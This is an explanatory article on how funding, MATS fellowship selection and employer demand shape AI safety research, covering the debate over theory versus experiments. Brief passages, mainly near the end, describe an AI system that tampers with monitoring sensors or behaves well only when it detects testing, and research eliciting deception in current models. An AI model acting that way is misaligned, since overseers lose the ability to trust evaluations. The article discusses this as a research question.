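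Funders can easily check whether graduates have found jobs soon after a programme ends. Research quality takes longer to judge, and a programme's grant may be renewed three more times before a graduate's theory proves useful. A funder that ignored jobs would have to rely even more on reputation, which could be worse for unknown researchers than an imperfect count of jobs.

Private judgement also has weaknesses. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said its panels spend a month or two on applications and then direct millions of dollars based on common sense. He asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving needed such rare experts if that worked. Muehlhauser replied that his staff increasingly design new projects and recruit founders for them, which takes more time and knowledge. He added that he knew things about some of the fund's grantees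 that made him doubt them, and another reader suggested that he tell the fund.

The two funders aren't fully separate either. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also pays for some grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. For example, he and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, both supported the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026.

### What funders could change

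Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes choose their measures of success in advance. This would make their reporting more honest, but it wouldn't solve Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because a programme that commits to a single measure, such as full-time jobs, has even more reason to concentrate on it. Funders could ask for a second measure that doesn't depend on whether fellows find jobs. Kidd has suggested having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of the programme, and the panel could do this without knowing who had found work.

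Programmes could also publish results for each stream, which would make the trick shown in the table obvious. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants, and hopes it will eventually help track the effects of training programmes. People can opt out, so the database would need to record how many do.

Separate budgets would stop theory from competing with empirical work for the same places. Holmström and Milgrom recommended something similar inside firms, with one person doing the work that managers can measure and another doing the work they can't. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already divides some of its money into separate tracks. Its 2026 round had a "fairness" track with $2 million to $4 million and three recommenders of its own. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the main track would have $10 million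 to $20 million and six recommenders.

A similar track for theory would need recommenders who can judge theory, and they might favour their own schools of thought. If it received few good applications, it would have to fund weak projects or leave money unspent. The track needn't be large, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, and 5% of that would pay about 49 theorists the equivalent of a MATS stipend for a year.

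Retrospective prizes reward work after its value has become clear, so judges don't have to predict which ideas will succeed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate company that pays out some of the grants the fund recommends, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a particular kind of safety inspection between frontier labs. Unlike that prize, which has a goal fixed in advance, a prize for theory would have to reward results that nobody had thought to ask for.

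A newcomer can't live on a prize she may win in five years. A 10% chance of $200,000 is worth $20,000 on average, less than a third of a year's pay at the summer 2026 MATS rate. Prizes would therefore work best alongside ordinary grants, or if investors paid researchers now in exchange for a share of any later prize. A reader of Bergal's article proposed that people who leave their jobs to start training programmes get a stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find decent work. A funder could reduce the risk for theorists in the same way.

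### Donations from lab staff and lab shares

Money from the labs may soon exceed everything philanthropists now spend on AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies have gone public. Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their wealth to charity, and the OpenAI Foundation has hundreds of billions of dollars in assets.

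This forecast covers all charitable causes, and much of the wealth is in shares whose price could fall. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive between $1.85 billion and $5 billion a year. Coefficient Giving plans to spend just over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, up from more than $400 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much lab staff have donated to AI safety in 2026 or who received it, so the effect on training programmes is still mostly speculative.

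Donors who own lab shares have a conflict of interest. An employee with $10 million in shares might be choosing between a grant for interpretability research that her company could use and a grant for a campaign to halt the training of larger models. If the campaign succeeded and the share price fell by 20%, she would lose $2 million. If she had already given the shares to a charitable fund, she would lose nothing herself, but the fund would have $2 million less to give away. Selling the shares before choosing would remove the financial conflict.

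A donor who works at a lab might prefer interpretability research because she works on similar problems and can see that it is good. Lab staff could therefore steer money towards the kind of research labs do without any thought of profit. But they can also understand technical work that other donors can't, and some may use their wealth to support ideas that their employers reject.

A donor's stake in a lab needn't determine what they support. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities. But Tallinn was already rich when he invested, and an engineer whose savings are nearly all in one company's shares may find it harder to fund a campaign against that company.

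New donors won't necessarily bring new opinions about what to fund. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. If lab staff follow the same advice, a programme could have many more donors and still depend on the judgement of the same few grantmakers.

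## How mentors and employers select newcomers

An applicant to MATS has to score well in a central review and then persuade a mentor to choose her. After the fellowship, she has to persuade an employer to hire her. Being able to run experiments quickly helps at nearly every step. Theorists have a separate route into MATS, but few employers look to hire them afterward. The scores and tests used in selection are weak predictors of who will do good research.

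### From application to offer

For the winter 2027 round, MATS first asks applicants for their background, written answers and the names of two referees, and gives them a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants in the empirical track then take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants in the theory track skip these assessments and apply directly to streams. Mentors review the applications, often hold interviews or set further tests, and rank the people they want. MATS then matches these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

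Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the latest round had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. He thought Anthropic's fellowship accepted around 2%.

An unsigned analysis of the fellowship's admissions records, MATS (2026), gives much more detail. It appears outside MATS's own website and may be an internal draft, so its figures need some caution. The table uses numbers for summer 2026 from one part of it, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

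| Stage | All applicants | Chose empirical track | Chose theory track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

About 6.4% of MATS applicants who chose the empirical track received an offer, compared with 5.2% of those who chose theory. These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. MATS made only 126 offers, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants had also chosen the empirical track, and some of them may have joined an empirical stream.

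The largest cut came before mentors reviewed anyone. A language model graded the applications, and in the empirical track MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning and software engineering made up 80% of technical execution (28% of the total), and mathematics made up the other 20% (7% of the total).

MATS also multiplied applicants' research-skills grades by 0.85 if their experience was adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A mathematician with a grade of 4 could drop to 2.4, behind an experimentalist with a 3. This makes sense if mentors need someone who can start work immediately. But it lowers the grades of experts from other fields who apply to the empirical track, and Kidd thinks new research directions will mostly come from such people.

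### What the coding test predicts

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that the fellowship used in three earlier rounds. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Once the fellows had started, their coding scores had almost no relation to their mentors' opinions of them. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

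Coding skill could matter a great deal among applicants and still look irrelevant among fellows. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and an applicant with a poor coding score usually needed some other outstanding strength to get in, so they could do as well as a brilliant programmer. But the data suggest that, among people good enough to be fellows, a few more points on the coding test are a poor reason to prefer one over another.

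Other information in the applications was somewhat more predictive. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds, with fewer than 70 fellows in each. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that an applicant's publication record most consistently predicted both mentors' ratings and whether fellows later published. MATS therefore has good reason to favour people who have already published, even though this puts someone with years of unpublished theory at a disadvantage.

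For summer 2026, many empirical streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. Test scores barely correlated with the main application score, so the test probably measures something that a CV leaves out. The analysis appeared before mentors had rated the summer fellows, so it couldn't show whether high scorers went on to do better research.

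The analysis recommends dropping the commercial coding test or giving it less weight. MATS still tests coding for the winter round, but now assesses research taste in the same stage.

### What mentors want

Kidd said MATS tries to provide "something like a service to mentors" when it selects fellows. A mentor can replace the standard tests with her own task, and MATS will arrange for contractors or software to do the first round of marking. Kidd likes these tasks best because they are closest to the research.

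Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours investigating a problem and then present what they found. They can use AI. A rejected applicant still has a finished project to show other programmes, but ten hours is rarely enough to make progress on a new theory.

Mentors differ in what they look for. In MATS's *Anthropic*, which describes the company's stream, the mentors want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind says in MATS's *Summer 2026* that he prefers fellows who work fast, even if they have less sense of what to do next, because he can steer them and finds it harder to teach speed. The same page describes a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, whose mentor considers an applicant's fit roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times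 mathematical skill". The Alignment Research Center wants a strong background in mathematics. Applicants can therefore prepare to meet theoretical mentors' standards, but a philosopher with little mathematics has few places to apply.

At least 13 mentors in MATS's winter 2027 round work at frontier labs. Anthropic's stream has 11, and MATS says the round also includes mentors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The full number is probably higher, but MATS names few employers in its list of streams, *Find your fit in AI safety research*. The list has at least 37 empirical streams and six theory streams. Four of the theory streams also appear under the empirical track, and the other two belong to the Alignment Research Center and to Richard Ngo.

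MATS also selects its mentors. Kidd said that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates every applicant. MATS then adds some people to broaden the range of research, because it thinks the committee may be biased. *MATS mentor selection* reports that for winter 2024–25 MATS considered both the committee's average ratings and whether a mentor would add diversity. A contrarian whom most of the committee think mistaken would probably have to be one of the people MATS adds for breadth.

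### Projects, references and first jobs

Fellows in Anthropic's stream choose from projects that the company's researchers pitch at the start, or propose their own. They have about a week to try some out and then submit their preferences. In the second week each fellow gets a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor. The stream's mentors say fellows often receive further funding to finish the work, usually publish it as first or joint first author, and often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

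A fellow in this stream can therefore work on a lab researcher's question from the second week until she finds a job. She may be glad to, since she chose the stream and ranked the projects. But she has little time to develop her own question, and she can get a paper and a good reference without doing so.

Kidd said that MATS fellows leave with a senior researcher's recommendation and proof that they passed a selective process, but that this often isn't enough to get them hired without a strong piece of work. Alumni also seem to think reputation matters. In a survey of 123 alumni, respondents most often credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger CV, ahead of new skills. The survey was voluntary, so successful alumni are probably overrepresented.

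References also help people get into MATS. The selection analysis found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chance of being ranked by a mentor more than any other type. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines whether the same references predict good work. The overall analysis found only a modest link, most of which other parts of the application could explain. A newcomer from a mathematics or philosophy department is less likely to know anyone at an AI safety organisation who could write a reference.

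Employers told Kidd that they had money and vacancies but couldn't find enough good candidates. Some of their teams had grown so quickly that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. A manager with that many reports needs recruits who can work with little supervision and soon lead others. A finished experiment is good evidence that a candidate can do this. A theorist with a promising but incomplete idea may need many hours of a senior colleague's time before anyone can tell whether the idea works.

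The lab postings fit this account. Anthropic looks for engineers who have already done some empirical research, and none of the seven lab job titles in the salary comparison refers to theory or mathematics. Labs may still hire theorists under general titles such as "researcher", and OpenAI's alignment post is open to people with a doctorate.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The best-known account of what employers want is Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In winter and spring 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each. Kidd now describes them as lab leads and hiring managers, but the original post also mentions social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous, and the post combines them into a general view, so readers can't check how many employers held a particular opinion.

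MATS sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI safety to practical methods, and in doing so open new research directions. Kidd's examples include Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control, and Paul Christiano.
- Iterators advance an existing direction, mostly through experiments. They need good research judgement as well as engineering skill. Kidd names Neel Nanda and Anthropic's Ethan Perez.
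- Amplifiers help other researchers get more done, usually as research or project managers.

| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors appear only in the last row, where they come second. Kidd said that everyone wants to be an "ideas guy" but very few people want to hire one. Part of his explanation is that the best connectors are already well known and often run their own organisations. They don't need to answer job advertisements, so low demand in the interviews doesn't mean that employers think new ideas are worthless. This doesn't help an unknown connector, who has to become well known for an idea before anyone will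 pay her to develop it.

Iterators can also be theorists in principle, since a mathematician can extend someone else's framework. According to the summary of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, iterators are strong empiricists, and frontier labs wanted experienced ones with machine-learning backgrounds to work through a backlog of experiments. More computing power or better AI tools could change that need.

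In January 2026, Kidd predicted that amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after type within a year or two, because AI tools are reducing the technical skill that research requires. At the time, most employers still wanted iterators. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for anyone trying to build up the field. Kairos's plan to train generalists fits his forecast, but it isn't evidence that labs have changed whom they hire. Even if labs do start hiring more amplifiers, the new jobs would go to managers with research experience. A theorist might benefit instead by using AI to run experiments she could not have programmed herself.

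### Choosing a 12-week project

A newcomer who knows that employers favor fellows with papers may choose the project more likely to produce one. As an invented example, suppose she can run an experiment with a 70% chance of producing a paper in 12 weeks, or work on a theory with a 10% chance. If employers hire 50% of fellows who have a paper and 10% of those who don't, her chance of being hired is 38% with the experiment and 14% with the theory.

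- With the experiment, her chance of a job is (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.38, or 38%.
- With the theory, it is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.14, or 14%.

The difference is 24 percentage points, and it comes from multiplying two gaps:

(0.7 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.24

The first gap is how much more likely an experiment is to produce a paper, and the second is how much a paper improves her chance of being hired. If either gap were zero, her choice of project wouldn't affect her job prospects. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

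| Assumption | Experiment | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 38% | 14% |
| Employers hire only 25% of people with a theory paper | 38% | 11.5% |
| More time raises the chance of a theory paper to 40% | 38% | 26% |
| Employers hire 30% of theorists without a paper | 38% | 32% |

A theorist's chances of being hired depend mostly on how employers treat applicants without a paper, because nine out of ten of these projects end without one. If employers valued a theory paper half as much, her chances would hardly change. But if they hired 30% of theorists who had no paper, most of her disadvantage would disappear, and at about 37% all of it would. They could assess these theorists by reading their notes, setting them a mathematical problem or trusting their mentors' recommendations.

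More time would also help. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for its extension. The longest extension gives a theorist about 15 months in total, provided her mentor and the reviewers can see some promise in the first few months. Her savings and visa also matter, because if her application is rejected, she has no income once the stipend ends.

The example treats every job as equally attractive. Someone who wants to work at the Alignment Research Center might gain little from a paper on monitoring chatbots, and someone who would hate running experiments might prefer a 14% chance of a theoretical job. The pressure is greatest on people who like both kinds of research and mainly want to stay in the field.

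### How well early judgements predict success

Kidd defends practical tests on the grounds that they resemble the job. A fellow in an empirical stream will spend much of the week writing code and interpreting results, so a mentor learns something useful by watching an applicant do this for ten hours. He also said that people who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS on average. If so, mentors who prefer applicants with finished projects may be choosing better researchers, and not just people who are good at impressing them.

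This argument is strongest for experimental work. A mentor can use a coding task to find out who will finish an experiment this summer, but it's little help in finding someone who will spend three years on a question nobody else has thought of. Testing research taste is more useful for that, but MATS has only just begun to do it widely.

Thomas-Walters cited ratings of 60 junior researchers from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan. If the changes between Chan's earlier and later ratings followed a bell curve, nearly half of the researchers' ratings changed by more than a point out of ten. An employer who interviewed only the people Chan first rated above average would have missed one of the two who did best.

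These are one man's ratings, and his later opinions could be wrong too. But he had probably seen more of these people than most reviewers see of an applicant. Chan points out that even after a work trial or a day of interviews, an employer has seen only a few hours of someone's work. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. A later review of the post argued that the problem had grown by late 2024, because more people wanted to enter the field and mentors were spending more time on their own research.

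Medicine has a similar problem. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared doctors' applications to five emergency-medicine training programmes with their later performance, and found that the factors used to select them correlated little with it. Like MATS, the programmes could rate only the people they had accepted, so applications may be more useful for ruling people out than this result suggests.

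Newcomers are also harder to judge in alignment because, as one commenter on Chan's post observed, many AI safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work useless or even harmful. Unlike emergency doctors, who usually agree on whether a patient recovered, alignment researchers can disagree about whether a theoretical paper should have been written. A low rating for a contrarian applicant may therefore reflect the reviewer's opinion of her subject more than her ability. MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and often accepts people who have applied several times, which helps with random error but helps less if the next mentor has the same objection.

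### Connectors who founded organisations

MATS does admit some connectors. Kidd names three alumni with new research directions who founded organisations: Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Paul Riechers of Simplex and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team. *Applying to MATS* counts more than 30 such groups, though many of them may pursue established ideas. Riechers now runs a stream with Adam Shai in both the theory and empirical tracks, so he can choose fellows who share his interests.

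Lab mentors can also encourage new directions. Kidd thinks Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, has probably done more than any other MATS mentor to develop connectors. Hubinger had no time to mentor in the summer 2026 round.

These founders are weaker evidence that the selection process is open to pure theorists. Kidd describes connectors as having both theoretical and empirical skills and being able to succeed in several kinds of job. They can pass a coding test and publish an experiment while they work on a larger idea. He thinks most of them developed their ideas during a science doctorate or over years of discussion in the AI safety community. He would advise a strong iterator against giving up experiments to look for a new paradigm. Someone with an equally good idea who can't program has far fewer ways into the field, and no one has checked what became of the ideas of theorists whom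 MATS turned down.

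## Arguments over whether the incentives push research towards easier problems

Many theorists think alignment researchers have concentrated on problems where they can show progress and neglected harder, more important ones. The best-known version of this argument hardly mentions pay. Other critics blame the labs, either for steering idealistic newcomers towards research that improves products or for making the whole field too optimistic. Defenders of experimental work reply that experiments are popular because researchers find mistakes through them that they would miss by reasoning alone. Much of the dispute is about whether experiments will still reveal failures once AI systems are more capable than the people testing them.

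### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park. Wentworth, a theorist, believes that most researchers choose "problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". His main argument goes like this:

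1. Easy problems produce visible results within months, and the hardest ones usually don't.
2. Researchers and funders can see results, but they can't easily see whether the work makes human survival more likely.
3. People with results carry on, while people without them give up or lose their funding.
4. The field therefore fills up with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter most.

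In his example, two newcomers join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check for themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, rightly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

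To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After two years, 9 people are working on hard problems and 64 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 12%. This could happen without anyone switching from a hard problem to an easy one, even if everyone earned the same salary.

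The numbers would be the same if the hard problems were impossible, and in that case the field would be right to lose those 91 people. Wentworth accepts that this model doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones to work on. He assumes they aren't, and refers readers to earlier posts for the reasons.

He also thinks newcomers avoid hard problems even without pressure from funders. In another example, Carol realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. People could then mistake failure for success, so trial and error would stop working. She wonders whether a solution could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. More often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

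Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. University effective altruism clubs have supplied many newcomers, and he thinks typical science and engineering undergraduates lack the skill to work out how to approach the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, whatever their formal qualifications, and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

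Funders matter in this explanation because they renew Bob's grant but not Alice's, while pay and placement rates play no part. Labs appear mainly as an example of how convenient ideas win. An imaginary chief executive who wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) consults two safety experts. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views could just about justify racing, so the executive adopts the second view. All of this could happen even if labs paid no more than universities, although high pay and placement targets might increase the reward for visible results, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem.

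Some commenters tied the argument more closely to labs and funders. One guessed that labs, which do engineering-heavy safety research, select good engineers, who can make quick progress on well-defined problems without having to ask whether those problems matter. Another guessed that the incentives around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) were about as important as recruitment.

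### Replies to Wentworth

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Leo Gao, who was working on interpretability at OpenAI, argued that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in most fields, but "there will be a few people who still do good work anyways". He compared Wentworth to the language experts who once insisted that neural networks only matched patterns and would never lead to real understanding. Those experts were right about many of the networks' weaknesses, but scaling the networks up still turned out to be progress. Gao thought at least 90% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were useless for building AGI, yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast.

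Wentworth answered that the amount of poor alignment research worries him less than its popularity, since the most popular work is among the worst. Gao said that popularity had also been misleading in language model research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve with size, when it came out. If he is right, popularity is a poor guide to what will work. That should also encourage theorists, because the field could be overlooking a good theory too.

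Wentworth and Gao agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects. Gao also defended other research, including debate, the study of how networks generalise and experiments that try to produce deceptive behaviour in current models. Wentworth called this other research basically useless for aligning AI that is much smarter than people, apart from some work on the mathematics of how networks learn. They therefore disagree about which experiments will still be relevant to more powerful AI, and Wentworth doesn't reject experiments in general.

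A reviewer who returned to the post about a year later argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Suppose a hard problem is worth 100 points and a researcher has a 1% chance of solving it, while an easier one is worth 5 points and she has a 50% chance. On average she gains 1 point from the hard problem and 2.5 from the easy one. Wentworth could accept both probabilities and still object that the easy problem is worth nothing if the solution won't work on superintelligent AI.

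The same reviewer said that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of MATS fellows, but agreed that people at labs have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer found the story of Carol insightful, and thought researchers could also do great work by following a well-developed curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth cited as an example of good research, but he found blanket dismissals of other alignment work silly. He considered research on debate vitally important and thought that frightening demonstrations had probably influenced policy more than deep theory.

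A theorist who had received support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested a cause unrelated to labs. In the theorist's account, MIRI pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which convinced many people that any similar approach was hopeless. This could have turned recruits away from theoretical work even if empirical jobs had paid badly.

Others doubted that the field mainly lacks physicists. One thought a willingness to remain confused was rarer, and noted that Einstein and Darwin went for years without publishable results on their main questions. Another saw a large funding problem here, because a funder can't easily tell such a person from someone who is simply stuck, but had no solution. A physics doctoral student asked how to get involved and said their only lead was MATS, where they expected to do streetlight research. If many people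 like this student stay away, MATS's reputation for empirical work may reduce the number of theorists who apply.

### Interpretability and the space race

Another argument, popular on LessWrong, compares interpretability research to the US space programme:

1. Powerful institutions give more support to idealistic projects that also serve their own goals. Scientists on the Apollo programme could feel that they were exploring space while the government gained technology that was useful for missiles.
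2. Researchers who can see inside a model may also discover how to make it more capable.
3. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to favour interpretability over alignment research that they can't use.
4. Newcomers who want to prevent a catastrophe may end up helping labs build dangerous systems sooner.

The history supports this only in part. One commenter pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went to launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. Another thought Apollo's main purpose was to impress neutral countries during the Cold War.

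The claim that interpretability makes models more capable is also disputed. One critic knew of no major advance in capabilities that had depended on interpretability. The critic wrote that labs find it more attractive than "weird philosophy" but far less attractive than training models on human feedback, which helps products directly. Someone else replied that interpretability researchers such as Chris Olah had changed many people's understanding of neural networks, and that this had probably led to better models in ways nobody can trace.

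The critic thought interpretability was popular because newcomers can find well-defined projects and quickly see whether they are making progress. This explanation is close to Wentworth's and doesn't depend on a commercial motive. The person who proposed the comparison said they could easily be convinced that this and the value of interpretability for later careers were main causes.

The career explanation is the most closely connected with pay. People who study interpretability learn machine-learning engineering, so those who can't find alignment work can take a well-paid ordinary job. Suppose a newcomer has a 40% chance of getting a $150,000 alignment job whatever she studies. If she doesn't get one, she can earn $200,000 as an engineer after studying interpretability, or $80,000 in another job after studying theory. Her expected pay is $180,000 with interpretability and $108,000 with theory.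 High pay elsewhere in the AI industry could therefore influence her choice of topic even if she never works at a lab and alignment employers treat the two subjects equally.

Critics disagreed about whether labs encourage this deliberately. One was confident that Google DeepMind would be less happy to let staff take time off to mentor newcomers if the projects didn't demonstrate engineering skill, but was less sure this applied to Neel Nanda, who seemed to have unusual freedom. Another doubted that anyone there sees interpretability recruits as future capabilities staff. Interpretability may also attract people who already enjoy engineering, in which case future pay may have little to do with their choice.

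The person who doubted the recruiting motive accepted that much safety work at AI companies is done for commercial reasons and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But they guessed that direct commercial benefits were the reason for less than half the work of the teams that focus on that risk. They based this estimate on personal experience, and labs don't publish figures that outsiders could use to check it.

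### Safety work that companies need anyway

Labs have their own reasons to make products safe, so donations for safety research may simply save them money. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made this argument about research that starts from the dangers of superintelligent AI and ends up as experiments on current models:

1. Donors want to support neglected work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.
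2. Companies already need to test their models, look for weaknesses and monitor them in use, because customers want reliable products.
3. Much research that starts from existential risk turns into testing and monitoring of this kind, although researchers continue to describe it in the original terms.
4. Donors are therefore paying for some work that companies would have done anyway.

The critic compared this to a charity that fears rogue self-driving vehicles and pays researchers to make today's vehicles safer. The work would be useful, but it would also lead people to adopt the vehicles sooner. If the same happens with AI, revenue from earlier adoption could help companies build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them.

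Companies have less reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people. Suppose a test costs $2 million and is worth $1 million to the company and $5 million to everyone else. The company won't buy it, even though the total benefit is three times the cost. Independent funding may also produce less biased results, because a company that pays for a test can choose the tester and may control what gets published.

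Donors need to know what the company would have done without their money, and nobody has answered that question about fellowships either. If a donor gives $10 million for testing and the company would have spent $6 million on the same tests, the donation adds $4 million of safety work and saves the company $6 million. The critic didn't estimate how often this happens. Some work on current models may produce methods that researchers can use on stronger ones, so a project's topic alone doesn't show whether a donor has wasted money.

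### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks good safety work can do harm if it solves the wrong problem. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. A legible problem is different from legible work, whose quality an outsider can judge quickly. A researcher could write an obscure proof about a famous problem, or run a clear experiment on a danger that no company leader has heard of.

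He assumes that leaders will delay releasing an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but won't wait for a solution to a problem they don't understand. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to work on the obscure ones.

For example, suppose a lab won't release a powerful model until researchers solve a well-known problem, which they expect to do in 2030. Other researchers will solve an obscure but deadly problem in 2029. If a surge of interest in the well-known problem brings its solution forward to 2028, the lab will release the model a year before anyone has solved the obscure one.

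This works only if leaders wait. If competition would make them release the model in 2028 regardless, solving the well-known problem by then prevents harm without bringing the release forward. Researchers might also help by explaining the obscure problem well enough that leaders take it seriously.

Even someone convinced by the argument may find it hard to act on. In a satirical dialogue, a newcomer hears how much good AI could do and, after years of effort, becomes a published AI researcher. A friend then explains that this work is harmful, so the newcomer moves to AI safety at great personal sacrifice. The friend objects that the new problem is too legible. The newcomer switches to another problem, and someone promptly makes that one legible too.

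One reader thought the loss was exaggerated, because a lower salary is only a missed opportunity. But a researcher who changes subject also loses part of the value of her skills, publications and contacts. Another reader was more worried about people who choose a subject mainly to win the AI safety community's approval. This reader argued that they would do better to develop integrity and deep knowledge, which remain useful when opinions about the best topic change. An AI researcher who cared more about understanding than citations might have invented interpretability without thinking about safety.

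### Lab influence on what researchers believe

Labs may also affect the opinions of people they don't employ. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, estimated that, weighted by ability, more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier labs. The labs benefit if people believe that alignment is fairly easy and that the work is on track. If the most respected researchers set the field's outlook, and most of them work at labs, then people outside the labs may become too optimistic as well.

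The Lightcone staff member thought it might have been better if AI safety had never become a single field. Researchers in existing disciplines would probably reason less well about AI, but labs would find it harder to influence them all. Alternatively, alignment researchers could create journals, membership rules or something like courts to change their shared views deliberately. One reader found the complaint too vague to be useful to anyone who wanted to help. Another replied that people who demand precise measures are sometimes just uncomfortable with uncertainty.

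Nobody has measured this effect, and the estimate of more than half is an impression. Lab researchers may be more optimistic because pessimists refuse to work at labs. They may also have seen encouraging results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who doesn't work at a lab, told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that language models understood human values better than people had expected, although he was "pretty confused" overall and thought this could be the calm before the storm. A survey could test whether labs change people's minds by asking researchers how hard they think alignment is before they take a job and again two years later, then comparing those who joined labs with those who joined nonprofits.

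### The case for experiments and lab research

Experiments can expose mistakes before researchers build on them. An argument with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 35% chance of being right overall. If testing raises the chance for each step to 99%, the overall chance rises to 90%. Conor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, has said that humans are "really, really bad" at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

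The history of AI supports the same conclusion. The older essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment mathematically because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". Engineers often improved neural networks through intuition and crude tricks, without a good theory of why the tricks worked, and the essay predicts that alignment will progress in a similar way.

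Theorists can answer that engineers could see when a network failed to recognise a cat, but Carol's problem is that a capable AI system might hide its failures. If it behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the researcher gets the same result as she would from a safe system. Experimentalists hope to learn about this by producing milder forms of deception in current models, where they can still check what happened. One of their main disagreements with theorists is whether these will resemble deception by a much more capable system.

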